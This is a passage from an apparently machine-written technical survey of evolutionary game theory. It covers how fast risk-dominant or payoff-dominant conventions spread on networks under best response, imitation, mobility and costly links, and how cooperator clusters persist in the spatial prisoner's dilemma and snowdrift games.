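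He measures the time until at least a share p of the players are on A and the probability that at least that share will be on A is p or more at every later date. Learning is fast for a family of networks if, for every p below 1 and all sufficiently low positive noise levels, this time has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of players. The limit may depend on the noise level, and it grows without bound as the noise falls toward zero.

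In Young's game, A is an innovation that pays more than the status quo when both players adopt it. The version of the running example with payoffs 3, 2 and 0 fits this description, so his results on speed also apply to the original payoffs, although A is not an improvement under those payoffs.

Young proves that learning is fast if every player belongs to an autonomous group of at most some fixed size, which must be the same for all networks in the family. A group is autonomous if, when everyone outside it is fixed at B and only its members revise, the configuration in which they all play A is stochastically stable.

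The table of cluster sizes shows that the grid meets this condition. A 5 × 5 block of A-players surrounded by B has the same potential as all-B, so it is already autonomous, and a 6 × 6 block raises the potential by 12. Every player on a large torus belongs to such a block, and outsiders who sometimes play A only help the block switch. Each block therefore reaches A within a time that doesn't depend on the size of the torus, and all the blocks can do so at once.

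The wait depends strongly on the size of the innovation's advantage. Suppose a player who switches away from A while the other player keeps playing A loses 2.2 instead of 3, which makes the critical share 0.476. A row must now have at least 11 players to offset its two extra boundary links. The critical cluster grows from seven players to 111 (a 10 × 11 rectangle plus one player), and the potential lost at the peak rises from 16 to 48. If the loss is 7 instead, the critical cluster is a single player, and the potential lost at the peak is 8.

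Young concludes that small improvements take exponentially longer to spread than large ones, so a large one may overtake several small ones that are not yet established. For this reason, he expects social institutions to change in occasional jumps. He also finds that if the advantage is large enough, learning is fast on any family of networks with a limit on the number of neighbours, whether or not people form close groups.

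Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, derive bounds on diffusion time that do not depend on the structure of the network. Under the logit rule, an innovation spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average if the error rate is at least 5 per cent and the innovation's payoff is at least 150 per cent higher than that of the status quo. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko, Peretz and Young, 2020) extends this work with an upper bound that holds for networks of any size and allows for different numbers of neighbours, one-way links and several competing innovations.

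In the running example, A's gain is only 50 per cent after the payoffs are rewritten as 3, 2 and 0, so the 80-period figure does not apply. But moderate noise can remove the long wait here too, even when everyone interacts with everyone. If the population is very large and payoffs are scaled as if each player had four neighbours, A's advantage is 20x − 8 when a share x plays A. Starting from all-B at T = 2.8, the share of A-players rises to about 12 per cent, where mistakes towards A balance corrections back to B. At T = 3 there is no such balance at a low share, so the share rises slowly past 18 per cent, then accelerates, reaching 90 per cent after about 25 rounds and settling at about 98 per cent.

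Players behave only slightly differently at these noise levels. One who sees only B-players chooses A about 5.4 per cent of the time at T = 2.8 and 6.5 per cent at T = 3. Below the threshold, at about T = 2.9, a large mixed population switches to A only after a chance event whose probability falls exponentially with population size. Above it, the ordinary rate of mistakes is enough to move the population to A.

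The time selection takes on random networks also depends on the noise level. Montanari and Saberi let the noise vanish on each network, and under that assumption selection is extremely slow on a large random network. Kreindler and Young keep the noise above a certain level. Both results are correct in their own range, so predicting how long selection takes in a real population requires an estimate of how often people depart from the best response.

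### Why Blume and Ellison seem to disagree

In his paper on best response without mistakes, Blume finds that coordination on the risk-dominant strategy takes longer with local interaction than with global interaction. This looks like the opposite of Ellison's conclusion.

If more than a share q of the players start with A and everyone responds to the whole population, A is the best response for everybody, and each player needs only one chance to revise. The time until the last player gets that chance grows like the logarithm of the number of players. It is about 10 rounds for 10,000 players and about 14 for a million.

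For local interaction, Blume starts with a finite group of A-players large enough to grow. He uses the theory of random growth to show that the group spreads outwards at a steady speed and eventually takes on a fixed shape. The time to cover a square box is therefore proportional to its side. In the running example with 11 × 11 neighbourhoods, a front advances about one row per round, so a group in the middle of a 100 × 100 box needs about 50 rounds to cover it, and one in the middle of a 1,000 × 1,000 box needs about 500.

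The two papers measure time from different starting points. Blume's global population starts with enough A-players to make A the best response for everyone, whereas Ellison's starts at the other convention and has to wait for mistakes to produce that many. Blume notes this himself, and regards the extra time that local spreading takes as minor compared with the difference in time spent waiting for mistakes. At ε = 1/100, 101 players who all interact would need about 10⁵⁰ rounds to reach the point where Blume's comparison begins.

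Hwang and colleagues also measure only the spreading stage in their simulations of the logit rule with long-range interaction. In their example, players who match get a payoff of 20/3 on one strategy and 10/3 on the other, and a mismatch gives nothing, so the critical share is 1/3. Half of the space starts with one strategy and half with the other. The risk-dominant strategy takes over after 7 or 8 units of time, and each player revises about once per unit. Their equations describe a population of n players reliably for a time of about ln n, or 11.5 units for 100,000 players, so the takeover is complete before the approximation fails. Like Ellison, they find that the shift from one convention to the other takes extremely long when everyone interacts with everyone.

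A-runs spread faster but take longer to start when neighbourhoods are wider. On a circle with two neighbours on each side, one B-player at each end of a long A-run is ready to switch at any time. With ten on each side, three are ready at each end, because the third still has eight A-neighbours out of 20. But starting a run from all-B then takes at least eight mistakes close together instead of two, and at low noise the extra wait for those mistakes far outweighs the time saved in spreading.

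## Copying successful neighbours and choosing partners

The general argument for risk dominance assumes, among other things, that players best-respond and keep the same neighbours. If either assumption fails, the payoff-dominant strategy can win. In the running example, players who copy their most successful neighbours, or who can leave bad partners, may settle on B and earn 4 per encounter instead of 3.

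### What a copier compares

Under the imitation rule, a revising player compares the last-round payoffs of the players he can observe, himself included, and adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most. Nowak and May's grid model uses this rule.

A best-responder compares what A and B would earn against the same neighbours, whereas a copier compares the earnings of players who have different neighbours, so the payoff level at each convention affects the copier's choice. An A-player among A-players earns 3 per neighbour and a B-player among B-players earns 4, so a copier who sees both chooses B. If the game instead pays 3 when both play A, 2 when both play B and 0 for a mismatch, the copier chooses A, although the best responses are the same in both versions.

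In some models, players instead adopt the strategy with the highest average earnings. Weidenholzer points out that, oddly, this rule can make the top earner abandon his own strategy. Suppose two players use one strategy and earn 1 and 0, while a third uses another and earns 2/3. The player who earned 1 then switches, because his strategy's average is only 1/2.

### Random partners

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, combine imitation with random matching. In each round, the whole population is paired at random, each pair plays once, and players revising their strategies can see what everyone earned.

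Take the version in which players copy the highest earner. If two players in an all-A population switch to B by mistake and happen to meet, each earns 4, more than anyone else, and everyone who revises copies them. Leaving all-B is much harder. As long as more than half of the population plays B, at least two B-players must meet, and they again earn the most. It therefore takes mistakes by half the population to leave all-B and only two to reach it, so all-B is the long-run outcome with six or more players. (The formal statement in Weidenholzer's survey names the risk-dominant strategy, but this is a misprint, since the proof shows the opposite.)

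In Robson and Vega-Redondo's own model, players copy the strategy with the highest average earnings, and the population still selects B. If everyone else plays A, two B-players who meet average 4, while the A-players average 3. To leave all-B, slightly more than a third of the population must switch to A, and every one of them must meet a B-player. The A-players then average 2, and the B-players average less than 2 because so many of them met A-players and earned nothing.

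In the model of Kandori and colleagues, where the risk-dominant strategy wins, every player meets every other player before revising their strategy. Two B-players among 101 each earn 4 once and 0 ninety-nine times, so nobody copies them. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result still holds if players change partners any fixed number of times before they revise, since the two B-players could meet every time. This is very unlikely, but its probability does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so how unlikely it is does not affect the comparison in the limit.

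The choice of imitation rule matters at an ordinary mistake rate. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that long-run behaviour depends on the population size and the mistake rate. Suppose that 100 players out of 10,000 play B by mistake. If players copy the strategy with the higher average payoff, B can spread only if about three quarters of the 100 meet one another, which practically never happens. If they copy the highest earner, a single meeting of two B-players is enough, and at least one occurs in about two rounds out of five. Both rules give the same prediction as the mistake rate approaches zero, but only the highest-earner rule makes the move to B quick in a large population.

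### Copying on a circle

On a lattice, a copier usually sees only the players he interacts with. As an earlier section showed, when each player has one neighbour on each side, the border between a long run of A-players and a long run of B-players does not move. *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2006) studies players on a circle and finds that the risk-dominant strategy is still selected when each player has two neighbours.

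This is because A can survive in a smaller group than B can. Two adjacent A-players in an all-B population earn 5 each and keep A, and every later mistake next to them adds to the run of A-players. Two adjacent B-players in an all-A population earn only 4 each, see A-neighbours earning 5, and go back to A. Leaving all-B therefore takes two mistakes, followed by single ones, while leaving all-A takes at least three close together.

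With wider neighbourhoods the payoff-dominant strategy can win. The condition uses rescaled payoffs, in which common B pays 1 and a B-player who meets an A-player gets 0. Call the payoff for common A α and the payoff for playing A against B β. In the running example α = 0.75 and β = 0.5. If each player has k neighbours on each side, the payoff-dominant strategy is the long-run outcome in a large enough population when

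k ≥ 1/(2 − α − β).

Here the right-hand side is 4/3, so two neighbours on each side are enough. Four adjacent B-players can start the change to B, because the two in the middle have three B-neighbours each and earn 12, while the A-player at the border earns 10. Once B is established, leaving it takes at least one mistake in every stretch of four players. In a population of N, that is at least N/4 mistakes, which is more than four when N is greater than 16.

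However, the border player also sees an A-player two places further into the A-run, who has only A-neighbours and earns 12 as well. The condition leaves this player out. The border player therefore faces a tie, and B spreads only if players sometimes break ties in its favour. With three neighbours on each side, the best-placed B-player in view earns 20 and the best-placed A-player 18, so B spreads outright. If the payoff from common A were 3.5 instead of 3, the condition would still require only two neighbours on each side, but B would need four just to tie.

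The same comparison works on any lattice. An A-player far from the border earns 3 per neighbour. A B-player earns 4 per B-neighbour and nothing per A-neighbour, so he earns more than that A-player only if fewer than a quarter of his neighbours play A. The next table applies this to a straight border between two large regions.

| Neighbourhood | Best-placed B-player in view | Best-placed A-player in view | A-player at the border |
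|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, one on each side | 4 | 6 | keeps A |
| Circle, two on each side | 12 | 12 | tie |
| Circle, three on each side | 20 | 18 | switches to B |
| Grid, nearest four | 12 | 12 | tie |
| Grid, 3 × 3 block | 20 | 24 | keeps A |
| Grid, 5 × 5 block | 76 | 72 | switches to B |

The B-players at the border always see a B-player with a higher payoff behind them, so they never switch to A. Ille's *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation* finds that, for imitation on a torus, payoff dominance plays the major role when players interact with few people and observe exactly those people. The four-neighbour grid meets both conditions, but the table shows that the outcome also depends on how far the common-B payoff exceeds the common-A payoff. If the common-A payoff were slightly above 3, the tie would become a standstill.

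### Seeing beyond one's own opponents

People often know how their neighbours' neighbours are doing. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and Efficiency*, separate the people a player interacts with from the people he can observe. Suppose that each player on a circle interacts with the k nearest players on each side and observes the m nearest on each side, where m > k. If 2k + 1 adjacent players choose B, the middle one has only B-neighbours and earns the highest payoff in the game. The nearest A-players are k + 1 steps from him, so they see him and copy him. The next A-players can then see another player who has only B-neighbours, and B spreads round the circle.

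When players on a circle interact with one neighbour on each side and see two on each side, three adjacent B-players are enough for B to spread to everyone. Leaving all-B takes at least one mistake in every stretch of three players, so B is selected when there are more than nine players. On the same circle, A is selected if players see only their opponents.

This also works on the four-neighbour grid if players can see two steps away. A B-player whose four neighbours also play B earns 16, the highest possible payoff, so everyone within two steps copies him. Five mistakes in the shape of a cross are therefore enough to reach all-B. Twenty non-overlapping crosses fit on a 10 × 10 torus, and B spreads back as long as one of them is intact, so leaving all-B takes at least 20 mistakes.

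Weidenholzer reports a general theorem for any network in which players observe others besides their own opponents. The payoff-dominant convention, B, is the only long-run outcome if the number of separate neighbourhoods exceeds the number of players in the smallest one, even when the alternative is half-dominant. Under best response, by contrast, B cannot spread from a finite group on any infinite lattice.

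In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses how hard to work, and the result depends on the lowest effort. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Imitation and the role of information in overcoming coordination failures*, find that players who copy successful choices end up at inefficient conventions on every network if they see only their opponents. If they can also see players beyond their opponents, efficient conventions emerge on networks that meet an additional condition.

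All these theorems let mistakes vanish. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations with mistake rates between 1 and 10 per cent. Their circles had 20 to 60 players, and each run lasted 200,000 rounds. After rescaling, their game is the running example with 2.8 instead of 3 for common A. They measured how a population divided its time between the two uniform conventions:

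| Condition | Share at all-B if it holds | Share at all-B if not |
|---|---|---|
| Players see beyond their opponents | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| More than (2k + 1)² players | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

More interaction worked against B, whether players had more neighbours or met the same neighbours more often. B needs at least two neighbours on each side, but widening the neighbourhood also raises the number of adjacent mistakes needed to establish B and lowers the number needed to remove it. With 60 players, the size condition in the table holds only up to three neighbours on each side, and most of the simulated neighbourhoods were wider. An earlier simulation study, *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2020), found that B often wins even where the 2006 condition on population size fails, and that its share falls gradually beyond that point.

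The runs were too short to erase the effect of the starting position. The population was in the all-B state 74.0 per cent of the time when more than half of the players started with B, and 37.1 per cent when fewer than half did. The effects of neighbourhood, information and population size remained when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues controlled for the starting position. How players broke ties, and whether they all revised at once, made no detectable difference. In their game, B is already ahead by 12 to 11.2 with two neighbours on each side, so the tie in the running example does not arise.

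### Moving away

Best-responding players can also reach all-B if they can choose whom they play with. On a lattice with fixed neighbours, a B-player with enough A-neighbours has to switch to A, whereas a player who can move can leave instead.

In *Local Conventions*, Ely lets players choose where they live. In the simplest case there are two islands, and each player earns the average payoff from playing everyone on his island. A revising player chooses a strategy and an island together. Suppose 100 players all live on one island and play A. If one of them moves to the empty island by mistake and plays B, anyone who joins him and plays B earns an average of 4 instead of 3, so everybody follows. A player who leaves an all-B island to play A attracts nobody. To end all-B, about 40 of the 100 must switch to A by mistake on the island where everybody lives.

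Ely also shows that players must be able to change strategy and island at the same time. A player who had to move first and change strategy later would be an A-player on an island of B-players, earning 2 instead of 3, so they would not move.

Having many small locations helps B for another reason, which Weidenholzer credits to Jörg Oechssler. Suppose that 100 players each start with A or B at random. If they all live in one location, the chance that B has a large enough majority to guarantee that it takes over is about 2 per cent. If they live in ten locations of ten players each, the chance that B has such a majority in at least one of them is about 85 per cent. Everyone else can then move there.

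In a model by Anwar, the islands have limited room. Suppose that 100 players share two islands with room for C players each, so that an island can have as few as 100 − C residents. If everyone plays A, B can take over an island when it is at its smallest, which takes mistakes by three fifths of its residents. Other players then move in until the island is full, and A can win it back only if two fifths of C players switch. The two numbers are equal at C = 60:

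- With room for 55, B needs 27 mistakes to gain an island and A needs 22 to win it back. Both islands play A in the long run.
- With room for 80, B needs 12 and A needs 32. One island plays B, and the 20 players for whom it has no room play A on the other.

The small island does not adopt the large island's strategy, because B would need 12 mistakes to take over the small island and A would need only 8 to return. Within an island, risk dominance still determines which strategy is selected.

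The equilibrium can also depend on the aims of whoever sets these limits. In *Social Planners and Local Conventions* (Shi 2011), planners decide how many people each location can hold and how freely people can move. Planners who care about the size of their population as well as its efficiency block all movement, and the risk-dominant equilibrium then prevails everywhere.

### Costly links

A player who moves to escape a bad partner also loses all his other contacts. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) instead let players choose each partner individually. Each link a player forms brings a deduction from his payoff, and when he revises he chooses his strategy and his links together. They find that players settle on the risk-dominant strategy when the deduction is small and on the payoff-dominant one when it is large.

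The threshold is easiest to calculate if only the player who pays for a link earns anything from it. In the running example, an A-player earns at least 2 from any link, so he links to everyone as long as the cost κ is below 2. A B-player earns nothing from an A-player, so he links only to other B-players. If a share x of the population plays A, the average earnings per potential partner are 2 + x − κ for A and (4 − κ)(1 − x) for B. These are equal at

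x = 2/(5 − κ).

The critical share is 2/5 when links are free, 1/2 when they cost 1, and higher when they cost more. For costs above 2, A-players also stop linking to B-players, and B's advantage grows further. With 101 players:

| Cost of a link | Mistakes to leave all-B | Mistakes to leave all-A | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | A |
| 0.5 | 45 | 56 | A |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | tie |
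| 1.5 | 58 | 43 | B |
| 2.5 | 75 | 25 | B |

The risk-dominant strategy normally has an advantage because it earns more than the other strategy when the two meet. A B-player who can cut links to A-players avoids these mismatches and saves the cost of the links.

The result changes if players cannot revise links and strategies together. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Jackson and Watts, 2001) studies a model in which a link needs the consent of both players, both bear its cost, and a player can change either a link or his strategy at a time, but not both. In the running example, both conventions are then stochastically stable at any link cost between 0 and 3, except in very small populations. If two players in an all-A population switch to B by mistake, they cut their links to the A-players and keep the one between them. Further mistakes can enlarge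 this group one player at a time. Two A-players in an all-B population lose their links to the B-players and can grow into a larger group in the same way, so neither convention is harder to leave than the other.

### Average or total payoffs

Players end up at B in Ely's model, where they can move for free, but at A in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, where they can form links for free. In *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2010) attribute the difference to how the models combine payoffs. Ely's players care about their average payoff, so they prefer one B-partner who yields 4 to 99 A-partners who yield 3 each. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players care about their total payoff, so they prefer the 99 A-partners, who together yield 297.

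If the islanders cared about total rather than average payoffs, a single B-player on an empty island would attract nobody. With 100 players, 43 would have to move there and play B before the others gained by following, since 43 × 4 = 172 is more than the 56 × 3 = 168 available at home. Leaving all-B would take only 40 mistakes, so A would be selected, though narrowly. With fixed neighbourhoods of equal size, the distinction doesn't matter, because the average and the total always rank the two strategies in the same order.

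Staudigl and Weidenholzer then limit the number of links each player can form, since few people have time for everybody. Total payoffs now work much like average payoffs, because a player with few links wants to use them on the best partners. Suppose that links are free and each of 101 players can form ten. If eight players in an all-A population switch to B, any other player can link to those eight, play B and earn 32, whereas ten links to A-players bring an A-player 30. Eight mistakes are therefore enough to reach all-B. Leaving all-B takes 93 mistakes, because after 92 the nine remaining B-players would each earn 32 from the other eight and keep B, and everyone else would link to them and return to B.

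In the running example with free links, B wins if each player can link to fewer than three quarters of the others. In every game of this kind, B wins at any link cost if players can link to fewer than half. Jackson and Watts also limit the number of links, but the limit does not change which conventions last in their model. Players in that model cannot drop their old partners and change strategy in one step, so a few B-players cannot draw in the whole population at once.

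Limiting how many links players can form thus helps B, but limiting how many people an island can hold hurts it, because people who want to play B can't move to a full island. Players in Staudigl and Weidenholzer's model can accept any number of links from others, so eight B-players can serve as partners for the whole population.

Reaching the better convention does not always leave players better off, because the limit on links also gives them fewer partners. With free links and 101 players, 75 is the highest limit at which B can still compete with A. If everyone plays B, each player then earns 75 × 4 = 300, the same as if everyone played A with 100 links each. Any lower limit leaves them worse off. If each link costs 0.5, B wins with a limit of 83, and players earn 83 × 3.5 = 290.5 instead of the 100 × 2.5 = 250 they would earn if everyone played A.

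## Clusters of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma

In a coordination game, copying successful neighbours can change which of two equilibria a population reaches. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and copying can keep alive a strategy that is no part of it. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s made these payoffs the standard ones:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
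|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to any mixture of neighbours on any lattice. Under the best-response rule, every player defects from their first revision onwards, so there is no critical share and no cluster of cooperators can grow.

Small noise only adds stray cooperators. Under the logit rule at a noise level of 1, a player on the four-neighbour grid whose neighbours all defect loses 4 by cooperating, and cooperates about 1.8 per cent of the time. If one neighbour cooperates, the loss is 5 and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent, so a stray cooperator makes its neighbours even less likely to cooperate.

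When players copy neighbors who earn more, cooperation can spread, provided that cooperators mostly meet one another. A cooperator among cooperators earns 3 per encounter, while a defector among defectors earns 1.

### Scores at the edge of a cluster

Nowak and May described the payoffs with a single parameter, b. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns b > 1, and every other payoff is 0. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector earns 0 whether he cooperates or defects, but giving two defectors a small positive payoff does not change the results. Each player on a square grid plays against the eight surrounding players and also against himself, which makes sense if each site stands for a group. All players then update simultaneously, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among himself and his eight neighbours.

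A cooperator deep inside a cluster earns 9, the most any cooperator can earn. Suppose that cooperators fill one side of a straight line and defectors the other. A cooperator at the line plays five cooperating neighbours and himself, so he earns 6. A defector at the line has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The cooperator never switches, because he can see a player behind him who earns 9. The only cooperators the defector can see earn 6, so he switches if 3b is less than 6. The whole row switches together, so the cooperators advance one row per round as long as b is below 2.

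A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. If b is above 1.8, this is more than 9, the most a cooperator can earn, so the cooperators around him copy him.

For b between 1.8 and 2, therefore, cooperators gain along straight edges while defectors gain at corners, and neither strategy can eliminate the other. The same counts without self-play give a narrower window at lower values of b:

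| Event | Scores compared with self-play | Condition with self-play | Condition without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector converts his neighbours | 8b against 9 | b > 9/8 | b > 1 |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows | 4 against 2b | b < 2 | b < 3/2 |
| Cooperators advance along a straight edge | 6 against 3b | b < 2 | b < 5/3 |
| Defectors advance at a corner | 5b against 9 | b > 9/5 | b > 8/5 |

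A lone cooperator always disappears in one round. A lone defector does not necessarily take over, because its success turns its neighbours into defectors. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, traces a lone defector in the game without self-play. It becomes a 3 × 3 square of defectors. If b is below 6/5, the square shrinks back to one defector in the next round, and the cycle repeats for ever. If b is between 6/5 and 7/5, the square shrinks to a cross of five defectors on the way back to one. Between 7/5 and 8/5 the square stays as it is, and above 8/5 it keeps growing.

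Cooperators can also survive where they cannot spread. Without self-play, the middle player of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators earns 8, and the most successful defector beside the block earns 3b, so the block stays intact until b exceeds 8/3.

### Why about a third of the players cooperate

Nowak and May found that, in the range between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settled at about 0.32 from almost any starting pattern, although the pattern kept changing. They estimated this share from the pattern that grows from a single defector in a field of cooperators.

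The defectors spread in a symmetrical figure that resembles a carpet. Whenever the number of rounds t is a power of two, they form a solid square 2t + 1 players wide. Over the next t rounds the corners move outwards by one step per round, while cooperators push in along the sides by one row per round. After i of these rounds, the figure fits in a square of width 2t + 1 + 2i. Inside it, the cooperators hold roughly four rectangles, each 2i deep and 2t + 1 − 2i long. If s stands for 2i/(2t + 1), their share of the square is

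4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)².

The share of cooperators is zero at s = 0 and at s = 1, when the defectors complete the next solid square. Its average over s from 0 to 1 is 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. The estimate is crude, and Nowak and May could not explain why it also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

Outside the window, the final share of cooperators depends on the starting pattern. In Nowak's runs without self-play on a 100 × 100 torus, an irregular, static network of defectors runs through a mostly cooperative population at b = 1.55. At b = 1.65, inside the window, clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up, and about 30 per cent of the players cooperate. At b = 1.70, a few static clusters of cooperators remain among defectors.

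The patterns also depend on the shape of the lattice. With four neighbours, the constantly changing mixture of cooperators and defectors appears for b between 4/3 and 3/2. With six neighbours on a hexagonal lattice, both strategies survive but the patterns are more static. The same happens if players are placed at random points and interact with everyone within a fixed distance, and Nowak reports no chaotic patterns on such irregular grids.

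### Revising one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that nothing in a society makes everybody revise their strategies at the same instant. They repeated Nowak and May's experiment with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid. When all players revised together, the carpet pattern appeared. When players revised one at a time, in random order and with scores kept up to date, everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported the same result from every start with at least one defector, and concluded that cooperation had persisted because the simulation updated all players simultaneously.

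Suppose one defector beside a straight edge switches to cooperation before the others in his row. The two defectors next to him then have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 4b, while the best cooperator they can see earns 7. They switch too if b is below 7/4, and cooperation spreads along the row. If b is above 7/4, they keep defecting, and the first player returns to defection because they earn more than any cooperator he can see. A new row of cooperators can then start only near the end of an edge, where a defector has fewer cooperators in front of him.

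A row that fills with cooperators from both ends also leaves a last defector in the middle, with three cooperators in front of him and one on either side. He therefore earns 5b. When b > 1.8, this exceeds the 9 earned by a cooperator whose neighbors all cooperate, so he converts the players around him and defection spreads inside the cluster. When all players revise simultaneously, the whole row switches at once and leaves no such defector.

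The carpet that Huberman and Glance chose exists only for b between 1.8 and 2, the range in which cooperators depend on players revising simultaneously. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that both strategies persist over a broad range of lower values of b even if players revise one at a time. In an example in Nowak's book, also with players revising one at a time, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators invades a population of defectors at b = 1.59 without self-play. This value is just below 8/5, the threshold at which a defector with five cooperating neighbours would begin to convert cooperators.

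The reply supports the claim that cooperators survive, but not the claims about the carpets or the constant near 0.32. Nowak accepts that random timing roughens straight edges and that rough edges favour defectors. Huberman and Glance also found that, under their own rule, cooperation recovers if players act on out-of-date scores. Longer delays lead to a higher long-run share of cooperators.

### Copying with noise

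Copiers in these models never err: the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), replaced this with a softer rule. A randomly chosen player X picks one neighbour Y at random and adopts Y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(Y's score − X's score)/K)).

K is the noise level. If Y's score is 0.5 higher than X's, X copies him 99 per cent of the time at K = 0.1 and 73 per cent of the time at K = 0.5. The formula is the same as the logit rule, but it uses the scores of two people instead of the payoffs of two strategies. X can never adopt a strategy that none of his neighbours uses.

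On the four-neighbour grid with self-play, Szabó and Tőke found that at noise level K = 0.5 cooperators take over completely if b is below 1.269, both strategies persist between 1.269 and 1.664, and defectors take over above 1.664. At K = 0.1 the threshold above which defectors take over is 1.847. With eight neighbours this threshold is below 1.4 at every noise level they tried, from 0.02 to 0.5, compared with 2 in the model of Nowak and May.

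So chance eliminates cooperators in the upper part of their range. In the lower part it helps them by removing small groups of defectors that would otherwise survive. A lone defector on the four-neighbour grid earns 4b, and the cooperators next to it earn 4, so one of them soon copies it. Each of the two defectors now has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that neighbouring cooperators earn, so one of the pair soon switches to cooperating. If the original defector switches, defection has moved by one step. Such groups move at random and can merge when they meet, whereas in the deterministic game they stay in place forever.

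These figures depend heavily on self-play, which gives every cooperator a guaranteed point. Without it, cooperators on the four-neighbour grid at K = 0.4 die out once b exceeds 1.073. This limit falls to 1 as the noise either vanishes or becomes very large. With b fixed at 1.03, cooperators survive only if K lies between about 0.08 and 1.15. The extinction at low noise is peculiar to lattices like the four-neighbour grid, in which no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Cooperators survive even as the noise vanishes on the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour grid, where neighbourhoods overlap.

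### How cooperators die out

As b approaches its upper limit, the share of cooperators falls continuously to zero. Szabó and Tőke fitted it with a power law,

share of cooperators ∝ (limit − b)^β,

and measured β at 0.56 for K = 0.1 and 0.59 for K = 0.5. An exponent this far below 1 means that the share drops ever more steeply near the limit. With β = 0.58, going from a tenth of the distance to a hundredth cuts the share by almost three quarters.

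The measured values agree with the exponent of directed percolation, a standard model for processes that can die out permanently, such as an epidemic in which infected people pass on a disease or recover. Near the limit, cooperators live in small scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish, as infected patches do. Only the balance between splitting and vanishing then matters, not the details of the game. Defectors disappear in the same way at the lower limit, although Szabó and Tőke could not see the power law there at low noise.

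This transition differs from the one in the Ising model, where noise keeps producing both strategies and the population moves between them forever. When players only copy one another, a strategy that has died out cannot return. On a finite grid, one of the two strategies must eventually disappear by chance, although Nowak notes that this can take longer than the age of the universe.

### Altruists on a circle

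The simplest case of surviving cooperation is one-dimensional and can be checked by hand. In 1998 Ilan Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked placed altruists and egoists on a circle, each with one neighbour on either side. An altruist gives each neighbour a benefit of 1 and bears a cost c. An egoist gives nothing and bears no cost, so egoism is always the best response. Each player adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff among itself and its two neighbours.

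When a long run of altruists borders a long run of egoists, the last altruist earns 1 − c and the altruist behind him earns 2 − c, an average of 1.5 − c. The first egoist earns 1. If c is below 1/2, the altruists' average is higher, so the last altruist stays as he is. The first egoist sees an altruist earning 1 − c, while he and the egoist behind him earn 1 and 0, an average of 1/2. Since 1 − c is more than 1/2, he becomes an altruist, and the run of altruists grows.

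Two runs of altruists stop growing towards each other when only two egoists remain between them. Each of these egoists earns 1, and neither wants to change. A single egoist between two runs earns 2 and converts both his neighbours, but the group of three shrinks back to one in the next round if everybody revises together. Altruists survive only in runs of three or more, and pairs of egoists can separate these runs, so where altruists persist they make up at least 60 per cent of the population.

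With rare mistakes, altruists are in the majority in the long run on a large circle. Three adjacent players who become altruists by mistake are enough for altruism to start spreading among egoists, but the number of mistakes needed to remove every altruist increases with the size of the circle.

*Evolutionary games on the lattice: death and birth of the fittest* (Foxall and Lanchier, 2016) proves a similar result for players on an infinite line who revise at random times and copy whichever neighbour earned more, ignoring their own score. Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, T for defecting against a cooperator and P for both defecting. If the players start at random and 2R is greater than T + P, the line freezes with both strategies present. The last cooperator in a run has one neighbour who earns R per encounter and another who earns (T + P)/2, and he copies the first. Axelrod's payoffs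 (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) just miss the condition because 2R and T + P both equal 6, but lowering T to 4 would meet it. The altruists on the circle would meet it for any cost below 1, which is twice the limit under averaging.

Whether cooperators survive can depend on how success leads to imitation. When Lanchier treated payoffs as birth and death rates, his simulations suggested that defectors always win the prisoner's dilemma, just as they do without a lattice. In that model, a successful player spreads his strategy faster, but an unsuccessful neighbour with a positive payoff also spreads his, so the high payoffs of the cooperators inside a cluster don't protect a cooperator at its edge.

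### The snowdrift game

A lattice can also reduce cooperation. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. Suppose that getting home is worth 4 and clearing the road costs 2, which the drivers share if both shovel:

| | Other shovels | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 3 | 2 |
| **Wait** | 4 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the running example with the two entries in B's row exchanged. Each player now does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, instead of the same. If everybody meets everybody, the population settles at two thirds shovelling, where shovelling and waiting earn the same. Biologists call a game with this ranking of payoffs the hawk–dove game.

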